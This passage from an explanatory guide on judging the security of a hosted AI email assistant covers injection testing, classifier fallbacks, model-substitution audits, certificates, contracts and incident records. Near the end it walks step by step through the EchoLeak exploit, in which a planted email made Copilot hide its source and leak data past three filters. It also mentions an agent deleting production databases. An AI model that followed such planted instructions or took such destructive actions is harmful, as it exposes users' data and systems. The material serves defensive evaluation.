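The tokens are fairly cheap. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens in and $50 per million out. If handling one email takes 15,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, a trial costs 20 cents and the 1,180 trials cost $236. An adaptive attack with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios would cost $1,600. Building the copy and writing good attacks will probably cost more than the tokens in either test, because people have to do that work.

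A vendor's terms may limit what a buyer can test, so the buyer should read them first and ask for written permission if they are unclear. The vendor has little reason to object to attacks on a mock inbox full of invented people, but more reason to object to attempts to extract instructions for a weapon. Automated monitoring may not distinguish either test from real misuse.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, anyone who uses Fable 5 has to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. That is another good reason to use dummy data, and it means the vendor will have a copy of any private attacks the buyer tests with.

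Even with permission, a buyer may be unable to test the model without the vendor's safeguards. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on, and according to its help page on the Fable models, some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer. The buyer should count blocked attacks separately from those the model read and ignored, because a block protects the customer records but isn't evidence that the model would have resisted. The same classifier might also block a genuine customer.

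### When another model answers

When a classifier flags a request, the vendor may send it to another model instead of blocking it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its apps passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Over the API, developers could opt in to the same fallback instead of getting a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes fallbacks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 also has them.

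Harmless work can trigger a fallback. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of scientific and engineering work, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to its hacking classifiers, although paddo points out that none of the tasks were about hacking.

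For security, the older model may be easier to hijack. In September, Anthropic included fallbacks in its injection tests for the first time and reported which model had answered. These are the results for Fable 5.1 without the extra injection probes:

| Test | Share that fell back | Successes on a fallback model | Successes on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 95% of answered requests | All | None in 369 requests |
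| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 64% of requests | All | None in 2,826 requests |
| Browser, professional attackers | 16% of attempts | 21 | 8 |
| Computer use, Shade | 10% of requests | 1 | 1 |
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 23% of runs | 1 in 1,653 runs | 4 in 5,471 runs |

In the browser test, attacks succeeded in about 12% of the attempts that fell back and 0.9% of the others. The coding results also explain why Fable 5.1 had seemed no better than Fable 5 against the original Shade attacker, which was attacking Opus 4.8 in nearly every case.

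Fallback probably changed the results for Opus 5 too. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade had broken Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. In September the number was 27, but Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. The number for Sonnet 5, which never fell back to another model, was seven in both months.

These comparisons between models aren't fair. The requests sent to the fallback model were the ones that looked most like hacking, so they may have included the strongest attacks. Gray Swan had also trained its attacker on earlier Claude models. On the injection benchmark, where most tasks were unrelated to hacking, the fallback model did as well as Fable 5.1.

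Still, a buyer who turns on fallback is relying on two models. An attacker could add a paragraph about malware to an email, hoping the classifier will send it to the weaker model. The boiler company should therefore log which model answered each request and test attacks on the fallback model directly. Alternatively, it could leave fallback off and send blocked emails to a clerk.

Anthropic's original plan would have been harder to detect. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still have answered requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would have made it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic disclosed this policy in the card but did not plan to tell users when it affected a particular request.

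After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden changes with a visible fallback. The revised card is dated June 11, within 48 hours of the release, although Willison quotes a notice that the change would roll out over that week. The boiler company doesn't develop language models, so the policy would hardly have affected it. But a buyer who compared the model's answers on everyday subjects before and after such a change would have found no difference, because the vendor altered only those on one subject.

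### Checking the model against its weights

Buyers can sometimes detect hidden changes by statistics. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two conditions that must hold for every input x:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

M* is the model in the contract, and S is the system that actually answers. Each can give a range of answers to the same input, and D measures how far apart the two ranges are. ε is a small allowance for harmless differences between computers. In the second condition, c is the bill, τ is the number of tokens the service actually used, and π is the published price for that many tokens.

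A vendor can break the first condition by secretly substituting a cheaper model, and the second by overcounting tokens. A buyer can't detect either from a single answer. The bill is especially hard to check for reasoning models, because buyers pay for hidden reasoning that can be more than ten times as long as the answer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for the first condition. It works when the model's weights are public:

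1. Choose about 25 prompts.
2. Collect some ten answers to each from the API, and the same number from a copy of the published weights, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Calculate the average agreement within the reference answers, plus the average within the API's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups.
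5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" many times and recalculate. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources differ.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two API answers agree at 24, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at 18. The result is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. It would be close to zero if both sources were the same model with the same settings.

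In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by compressing their weights or adding watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text). With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test for such changes had a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker against the mildest compression. When they substituted a different model, the test detected some swaps between Llama models about three times in four and all other swaps every time.

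They then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, counting each model served by each company as one endpoint. The endpoints came from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flag doesn't prove fraud or poor quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that a company might compress the weights, add a safety filter, rewrite prompts or change a default setting. Some of the flagged services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been, but the statistical distance predicted differences in coding accuracy only moderately well. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. They disclosed this and say they didn't share the work with any provider before publishing.

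The test also doesn't measure security. A flagged endpoint might be harder to hijack than the original. But if an endpoint is flagged, the buyer can't rely on others' attack results for the published weights, such as CAISI's for GLM-5.2, and should run its own attacks on the endpoint.

### Resellers and partial substitution

Later audits have found larger discrepancies among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions on a medical test correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the resellers examined. Unstable service can also lower scores, so the gap doesn't establish which model the resellers were running. Still, a buyer using those resellers would have been unwise to rely on Google's security results.

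*KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It flags 12 of 42 endpoints across 11 reseller platforms. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the audit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash passed on every platform that sold them. The pattern fits deliberate substitution, since resellers save the most money by swapping expensive models for cheaper ones, but the researchers repeated the measurements for only a few endpoints.

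These audits could test closed models because the vendor's own API served as the reference. A buyer who uses a reseller can do the same by opening a small account with the vendor. But a reseller that serves the right model with different settings may appear to have substituted another model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that all six third-party routes to one model differed from the official route, which passed a check against itself. The result applies to 12 fixed pieces of text and one set of request settings, and it doesn't show why the routes differed.

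A reseller could also send most requests to the right model and a few to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case for models with public weights. The method scores each answer by how unlikely the advertised model would be to write it. It then adjusts for anything that shifts all the scores together, such as a different randomness setting, and counts the answers that still look unusually unlikely.

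In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that 10% of the answers came from a substitute. Its highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 endpoints that the researchers assumed were honest. The API-TAIL team also adapted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for the same variety of honest settings, but this version never detected 10% substitution in their main comparison. In one setting, API-TAIL had no chance of detecting that 10% of answers came from the previous release of the same model, and a 7% chance when 25% did. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a suitable chip.

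*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. The boiler company should therefore make its audit prompts look like customer emails and send them from its normal account, mixed with real traffic.

### Watching a closed model for changes

A buyer who gets a closed model directly from its vendor has no independent reference to compare it with, so the buyer can't confirm that it is the model described in the system card. The buyer can only save answers now, collect more later and test whether the two samples differ.

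Detecting changes to a model can be very cheap when the API reports the probabilities of the tokens the model might generate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests one token at a time and tracks shifts in these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints and detected 37 changes. Of these, 34 were in models with open weights, which users might have expected to stay the same because the published weights don't change.

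Many vendors restrict access to token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues explain that attackers had used these probabilities to recover part of OpenAI's models. The restriction protects the vendor but also removes the buyer's cheapest check. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, because even a small change to the model can then alter which one usually appears. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found such prompts easily for most models.

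A detected change might make the assistant more secure, less secure or neither. By detecting changes, the boiler company can know when to rerun its attack test, which is useful if the vendor's contract doesn't require notice of changes. Evidence gathered before a change may also no longer apply. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that after an unannounced update, the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one it uses.

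Buyers need good records to interpret any of this. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared answers collected in 2025 and later under the name gpt-4.1 and found that the model behind the name had changed. The researchers couldn't say why, because the 2025 data didn't include which model had answered. They also saw a change in Claude within five weeks but couldn't tell whether it was real, because they had repeated each measurement only once. The boiler company should take several samples on the first day to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

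### A leak visible from outside

Customers can discover some weaknesses in a vendor's computers by timing its replies. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024 for shared caches, which make a reply arrive sooner if another customer has recently sent a request that begins the same way.

The researchers used two accounts. One played the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, sometimes repeatedly. The other played the attacker and sent a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending. They timed 250 of the attacker's requests and compared them with 250 requests that began with new random letters. If the provider kept no shared cache, the two sets of times should have looked alike. The researchers reported a cache only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once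 in 100 million tests.

OpenAI was among the seven providers that shared a cache between customers. It shared one for a model that turns text into numbers for searching, but not for the chat model in the audit. The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes.

The audit proved that information could leak between customers, but nobody stole a customer's text. The beginning of someone else's prompt is easier to guess if the prompt is a standard form than if it is a personal email. A test that finds no caching also doesn't prove there was none, because a busy network can hide small timing differences.

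*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, and examines a remaining danger at gateways such as OpenRouter. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests through its own account, the provider may treat them as a single organisation and let them share a cache. A buyer who uses a gateway can repeat Fahey's audit with two accounts, without seeing anyone else's data.

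### Defences that need the provider's help

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences meant to protect customers from a dishonest or overly curious provider. Customers can adopt only six of them on their own. One is Gao and colleagues' test, and the other five disguise sensitive text before it leaves the customer's computers. For instance, the boiler company could replace names and addresses with placeholders, then put the real ones back into the reply. This protects explicit details better than the meaning of an email, so someone with an unusual complaint might still be easy to identify.

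Ten more use cryptography or special hardware, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. Eight are protocols that let a provider run a model without seeing the customer's input. Only two of the eight have worked on models with at least seven billion parameters, and one of those took about five minutes per token. Another system proves that the right model produced an answer, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

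The tenth defence is much more practical. It uses secure chips like the one in Google's double-blind pilot and slows most requests by less than 7%. But the provider has to install the chips, turn on the protection and let customers check the attestation. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and laws and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used.

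## Audits, certificates and questionnaires

When the boiler company asks its vendor whether the model is secure, the vendor will probably send audit reports and certificates. The auditors check how the vendor runs its business, such as who may open customers' logs and what staff do after a break-in, but they don't test whether the model can be hijacked.

Buyers ask for such documents because they can't check for themselves. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes a pre-workshop survey in which 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though the sample was only 18 people from 13 organisations. The paper also says that assurance about a service is hard to get because of a lack of metrics and standards.

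| Document | Who checks | Against what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | An accounting firm | The vendor's own list of controls, and accountants' criteria for security | One date |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm | The same, plus whether the controls worked | At least three months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited certification body | A standard for managing AI | Normally three years, with yearly checks |
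| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor itself, and optionally an AI program | A list of controls for AI services | The date of the answers |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | An outside auditor and an AI program | An ISO standard or SOC 2, plus the list for AI services | Depends on the audit |

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. A control is any rule or mechanism that reduces a risk, such as requiring a manager's approval before an engineer can read a log. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that the report is not a certification, although people often call it one.

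METR, the evaluator that assessed Anthropic's pace of research, has published its own *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), which shows how these audits work. METR's managers described the platform METR uses to test models, listed its controls and left developers' sandboxes out of scope. An accounting firm then judged whether the description was fair and whether the controls, as designed, could meet the security criteria as of August 1, 2025, and signed its opinion on December 16. The firm did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, so the opinion holds only if Amazon's controls work too.

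A Type 1 report like METR's covers only the design of the controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of time. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, gives three months as the minimum period and six to 12 months as typical. ANS Group's *ANS 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) covers a full year, while the Type 2 report from QuesTek Innovations (2025) covers only November 27, 2023, to February 26, 2024. A logo on a vendor's website doesn't show which type of report the vendor has or how long a period it covers.

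Auditors usually test a control on a sample. Suppose the auditor picks 25 requests to read customer logs and finds that a manager approved every one. By the same reasoning as for the boiler company's 200 test emails, up to 11% of all requests could still have gone through without approval.

The larger limitation is that the vendor chooses the controls. The accountant DeKock (2024) explains in *SOC 2 Reports and Penetration Tests* that SOC 2 doesn't explicitly require any particular control, including a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Many companies buy a penetration test anyway because large customers ask for one. But these tests usually cover the network and the application, so a vendor can have a clean SOC 2 report without testing its model for prompt injection. This may improve a little, because the AICPA is revising its criteria and KPMG expects the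 new ones to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

Auditors also vary in how careful they are. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants warn that a push for quick, cheap reports may reduce quality and objectivity. According to the magazine's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA responded with a plan to contact the people who review the work of accounting firms that issue these reports, starting on June 1, 2026. A buyer can at least look up the firm that signed the report.

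### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company manages AI. The certification body checks for things like policies, risk assessments, named people in charge and a way of correcting mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the certificate as showing that "the management system exists". A certified vendor should have a process for deciding how much prompt injection to tolerate, but the standard doesn't set a limit, so two certified vendors can tolerate very different amounts.

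The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, offers its STAR for AI scheme as a way to add detail about a vendor's controls. The scheme rests on the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI services, and the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire in which the vendor explains how it carries out each one. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes the levels. At Level 1, the vendor publishes its unaudited answers in a public registry. The vendor can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, which scores them automatically and awards a badge. Level 2 requires both a pass from Valid-AI-ted and an outside audit. The audit can follow ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, the older security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or both ISO standards together.

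Valid-AI-ted scores the vendor's description of its controls without inspecting the controls. When the Alliance launched it in 2025 for an earlier questionnaire about cloud services, members could resubmit their answers without limit and other companies up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). Vendors can use the retries to fix real gaps, but also to learn which wording scores well. The rules in the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) also allowed a vendor to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and set a date for closing them.

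Even so, the questionnaire is probably the most useful of these documents for the boiler company. It is specific to AI, anyone can read it, and a vague answer about planted instructions is a good reason to ask the vendor a follow-up question.

### The Berryville argument

There is a serious case for judging a vendor by what it does. The best-known recent version is the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI*, published in May 2026. It argues that security is an emergent property of a whole system, so no benchmark can measure it, and that software engineers learned this slowly.

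Berryville recalls that in 1998 the software industry focused on penetration tests and on buffer overflows, a type of bug that lets an attacker's data overwrite a program's memory. Over about 30 years, security engineers went from attacking finished programs to reading the code, then looking for flaws in the design, and finally measuring what companies do. Berryville thinks AI security is now where software security was in 1998, with prompt injection and red teaming (hired attacks on a model) in place of buffer overflows and penetration tests.

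The main tool for measuring companies' security practices is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, which began with a study in 2009. Assessors interview a company's staff at length and record which security activities it carries out, so the company can compare itself with others. An early version listed 112 activities, including code review, staff training and working out how attackers think. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report*, covers 111 organisations.

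The best reason to want this kind of evidence about an AI vendor is that it might still apply to the vendor's later models. A system card describes one model, which the vendor may replace within months. A buyer who connects to an API is in effect buying a series of models, most of which don't exist yet and can't be tested. If the vendor reviews designs before building, tracks where its training data came from and fixes whole classes of flaw at once, later models should benefit. Such practices may also help against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a test can't include.

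Berryville thinks a similar movement will "probably" work for AI. In the meantime, it recommends cleaning up training data and adopting good assurance processes, but warns that even these won't produce a security meter. Gary McGraw, Berryville's cofounder, also helped create BSIMM, although his own page, *BSIMM*, lists the ninth edition as the last he worked on directly.

### Whether well-run companies suffer fewer breaches

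Process evidence predicts risk only if companies that do more of these things suffer fewer or smaller breaches. BSIMM can't show whether this is true, because its purpose is to describe what companies do. Black Duck's *BSIMM trends and recommendations* reports that an activity called "use code protection" became about 45% more common between the 14th and 15th editions. Companies' behaviour could change in this way without any change in the number of breaches.

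A proper comparison would need a lot of companies. Suppose that 10% of uncertified companies and 5% of certified ones have a serious breach each year, both invented figures. The formula for comparing two versions of the boiler company's assistant also works here:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 431

If certified companies had half as many breaches as uncertified ones, researchers would have to follow about 430 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer companies than that train leading models.

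Even a clear difference in breach rates between certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret. Companies that seek certificates tend to be larger and richer, and they may have cared more about security to begin with. They are also more attractive targets, and they may report more breaches because they notice more of them. For AI, the record is too short to be convincing. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, and the Cloud Security Alliance opened Level 2 of STAR for AI in November 2025. Certified AI vendors plausibly suffer fewer breaches, but the case rests on analogy and common sense.

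There is better evidence to suggest that a certificate can't help a buyer choose between models. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic was among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry. If that certificate was still in force in 2026, Anthropic produced both Mythos 5 and Opus 5 under the same certified management system, yet professional attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in more than six times as many browser scenarios as Opus 5.

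Another weakness of the comparison with 1998 is that programmers eventually got ways to rule out whole classes of bug, such as parameterised queries for SQL injection, while nobody has an equivalent for language models. Good process therefore does more to secure the parts of a system that are ordinary software, such as permissions, logs and searches.

Several of those parts belong to the boiler company. Six days after Berryville's paper, the Alliance released a maturity model for buyers as well as builders. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* describes 12 categories and five levels of maturity, and separately covers models that a company reaches through an API. The maturity model rates a company's whole security programme and explicitly does not measure any single AI project. The boiler company could therefore use it to find out whether anyone is responsible for the assistant,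 but not whether the assistant is safe.

### What seven sets of standards leave out

A vendor could follow every major standard and still leave the boiler company unable to check which model reads its email. Zhou and colleagues went through seven groups of standards and laws to see how well each covers six security goals, including service integrity. These are the nearest provisions they found for that goal:

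| Framework | Nearest provision |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (a list of common weaknesses) | Malicious components from suppliers |
| MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attack techniques) | Compromise of the supply chain |
| Cloud Security Alliance threat taxonomy and red-teaming guide | Insecure supply chain |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | Third-party components |
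| ISO/IEC 42001 | General management controls |
| EU AI Act | Poisoned pretrained components, for high-risk systems |
| China's generative AI measures and national standard | Security of training data and models |

Most of these provisions concern an outsider who inserts something harmful into the model before the vendor serves it. They don't cover a vendor or reseller who advertises one model and runs another, and Zhou and colleagues found none that entitles customers to check the model's identity or the token count they are billed for. However, the first three frameworks all list attacks that run up a customer's bill as a threat.

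Auditors could fill some of this gap without a new law. Security is generally the only compulsory category in a SOC 2 report, but a vendor can add others, including processing integrity. The vendor could then list a control ensuring that every request goes to the model the customer named, and the auditor would test it along with the rest. Customers still couldn't check individual requests, but they would have an auditor's findings as well as the vendor's claim.

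### Contract terms that produce evidence

Audit reports and certificates describe a vendor's past security, but a contract can oblige the vendor to keep supplying evidence. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), published with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, advises organisations to make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It suggests contracts that grant audit rights, restrict the use of customers' data for training and set out who is responsible for what. It also recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before use.

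The guidance is advice, and vendors don't have to accept any of it. Its list of suggested contract terms also omits two that matter a good deal for a hosted model, notice of changes and permission to attack it. The boiler company could ask for these five:

| Term | What to ask for | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Warning before the vendor changes the weights, filters, fallback model or default settings | The date on which its old test results stop applying |
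| Version pinning | A fixed, dated version, and several months' notice before the vendor retires it | Time to attack the new version before switching |
| Incident notice | A message within days if customers' data leaks or a working attack on the service comes to light | A record of failures that may never become public |
| Permission to test | Written consent to attack a copy of its own assistant | Its own success rates, repeated over time |
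| Audit rights | Full copies of outside reports, and a log of the model and token count for each request | Something to compare with its bill and its drift tests |

The vendor's notice of changes has to cover more than the weights. A new API default or fallback model, both of which Anthropic has introduced, could make an earlier attack test misleading even if the model's name stayed the same. Version pinning doesn't rule this out, because a vendor can keep the weights fixed and change the filters around them. The contract should therefore define the version as everything between the company's request and the reply.

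The contract also needs to define which incidents the vendor must report. If it covers only break-ins at the vendor, the vendor doesn't have to disclose that attackers have been hijacking other customers' assistants with a particular kind of calendar invitation. The boiler company would want to know about such attacks within the week.

Audit rights that let the buyer inspect the vendor directly are the hardest to get. A vendor with thousands of customers won't want each of them inspecting its offices, and the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. The vendor will probably offer its SOC 2 report instead. A log of which model answered each request is a smaller thing to ask for and more useful to this buyer. The buyer can use it to detect an undisclosed switch to a fallback model, but not deliberate falsification,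 because the vendor keeps the log.

A small customer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it should check them for these five items, since a general promise to keep data confidential or the service running doesn't include any of them. A customer's strongest bargaining power may come from its ability to leave. In the survey by Plexal and the Oxford centre, 28% of participants' organisations had changed vendors over problems with trust or compliance.

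If the vendor refuses a term, the company can sometimes make up for it with its own work. For example, if the vendor won't give notice of changes, the company could run its 590-email attack test every month for about $118 in tokens. It can't make up for a lack of incident notice on its own.

### The stranger's email again

Suppose the vendor sends the boiler company a clean Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed AI-CAIQ. The company can match its questions to them as follows:

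| Question | Where the company can look |
|---|---|
| Can the vendor's staff read our customers' emails without approval? | SOC 2 report, if the API's logs are in scope |
| Is someone at the vendor responsible for AI risks? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| What does the vendor claim to do about poisoned training data? | AI-CAIQ |
| Does the vendor attack its own models, and with what results? | AI-CAIQ for the claim, system card for the results |
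| How often would a stranger's email get customer records out of our assistant? | None of the three; only the company's own attack test |
| Which model read this morning's emails? | None of the three; the vendor's logs, if the contract grants them |
| Is it still the model we tested in June? | None of the three; notice of changes, or a drift test |
| Can the assistant open files that belong to other customers? | None of the three; the company's own permissions |

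The audit report in the first row is worth having because a break-in at the vendor could expose every email the assistant has handled. The boiler company can do little about that risk except choose a vendor with good controls and send it less data. It should check the report's dates, its scope and any outside hosts the auditor excluded. It should also check which duties the report assigns to customers, which may well include restricting what the assistant can access.

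None of this would stop the stranger. On the day of the theft, the vendor's staff could have had the right approvals, with the encryption working and the logs complete, and the model would still have followed the instructions in an email. An auditor who came the next morning might find every control in order.

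## Incidents, losses and insurance

Insurers price burglary and house fire cover using records of how often losses happen and how much each one costs, so they don't need to inspect every lock and chimney. The boiler company could learn things from similar records that it can't learn from tests, audits and certificates, but very few exist for attacks on AI systems.

### What an insurer needs to know

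An insurer's price for a year's cover starts from a simple sum:

premium = claims per year × average cost per claim + expenses + margin for error

The first product is the expected yearly loss again, minus whatever the policy leaves out. If claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, N past claims give the yearly frequency to within about 1.645/√N of its true value, nine times out of ten. To get within 5%, the insurer needs

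N = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

Actuaries have long used this number as a standard for trusting their own data. With ten claims, the margin of error is plus or minus 52%. The average cost of a claim is harder to estimate than the frequency of claims, because a few very large claims can dominate the average.

No single AI model is likely to stay on sale long enough to produce 1,082 claims. Anthropic, for instance, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. An insurer could pool claims across many models, as motor insurers do across cars, but models differ greatly in how easily attackers can hijack them.

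The assumption that losses are independent is also doubtful. An attacker who finds an email that works on a popular model can send it to thousands of that vendor's customers in the same week. An insurer could learn little from years of small, separate claims about how large the losses from such an attack could be.

### Where incidents get recorded

A hijacking enters the records only if somebody notices it, realises that a model was involved and reports it. Hijackings can be hard to notice. In 2025 researchers found a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent send private data to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the theft might leave no trace in the customer's own logs, because the agent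 ran on the vendor's computers.

Many victims have no duty to report the incidents they notice. In Britain and the EU, a company that leaks personal data must normally tell a regulator within 72 hours if the leak puts people at risk. But if a company's AI assistant leaks a price list or pays a fake invoice, the company often doesn't have to tell anyone.

People also disagree about what to count. Three kinds of event get filed under "AI incident", and a buyer should keep them apart:

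- An attack on an AI system, such as the stranger's email to the boiler company.
- An attack that merely uses AI, such as a phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot.
- An accident. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, gives the example of a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS Software in April 2026.

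Only attacks on AI systems show how often outsiders turn a company's model against the company. Criminals' use of AI may still increase the number of hostile emails, and accidents show how much damage an agent's permissions allow.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI incidents and hazards and summarises them with AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) classes cryptocurrency thefts of more than $600 million as an AI incident because the thieves used AI for deepfakes, deception and finding flaws. *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), from the same monitor, covers a product launch that might lead to harm. *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) is about AI that prevented losses. The monitor is useful for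 finding cases, but counting its pages would not show an insurer how often AI systems are attacked.

The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns a number to each publicly known flaw in a particular product, and analysts usually add a severity score out of ten. A model's general tendency to obey planted instructions doesn't fit this system well, because it isn't a single bug that somebody can fix.

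| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Mostly events that reached the news | Quiet losses; often the difference between attacks on AI and attacks that use it |
| CVE entries | Specific flaws in named products | The number of victims and the money lost; weaknesses that nobody can patch |
| Vendor disclosures | What the vendor found and chose, or had, to publish | Hijackings that looked like normal traffic to the vendor |
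| Breach notifications | Leaks of personal data | Often the role of a model; thefts of anything else |
| Insurance claims | Losses that a policy covers | Excluded losses and those below the deductible; insurers rarely publish details |

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of the boiler company's kind is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at the firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it worked:

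1. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request to a person. The wording got it past a Microsoft classifier that looks for planted instructions.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed its instructions. These told it to put the most sensitive details it could find into a web address in its answer, and not to mention the email.
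3. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a style that puts the address on a separate line.
4. The address was supposedly that of an image. The employee's program tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, so nobody had to click on anything.
5. The program would load images only from approved sites. The researchers got round this with a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list. It fetched the attacker's address on the program's behalf, and the stolen data went with the request.

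The attack got past three protections in a row: the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites. Multiplying failure rates is reasonable for accidents, but it is misleading for a patient attacker, who can work on each protection until they find a way round it, as the researchers did here. An analyst who thought that each protection would stop 90% of attacks might have multiplied the three failure rates and put the chance of success at one in 1,000.

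Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The attack worked on a real product, but the known attackers were researchers, and there is no known loss. Readers can easily miss this because Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "Real-World" exploit and their introduction says it was "weaponized".

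*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of the same type in the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The earlier attack also began with an email that made Copilot search the inbox, but the victim had to click a link before any data left.

An insurer might still try to estimate how often thefts through EchoLeak occur. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. With no known thefts among 10,000 businesses, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.03% per business. This assumes that every theft came to light. If victims would have noticed only one theft in 100, the bound rises to 3%, and an attack that includes instructions for the assistant to hide its source may well be noticed even less often. The bound also covers only a period when few people, if any, knew how to carry out the attack.

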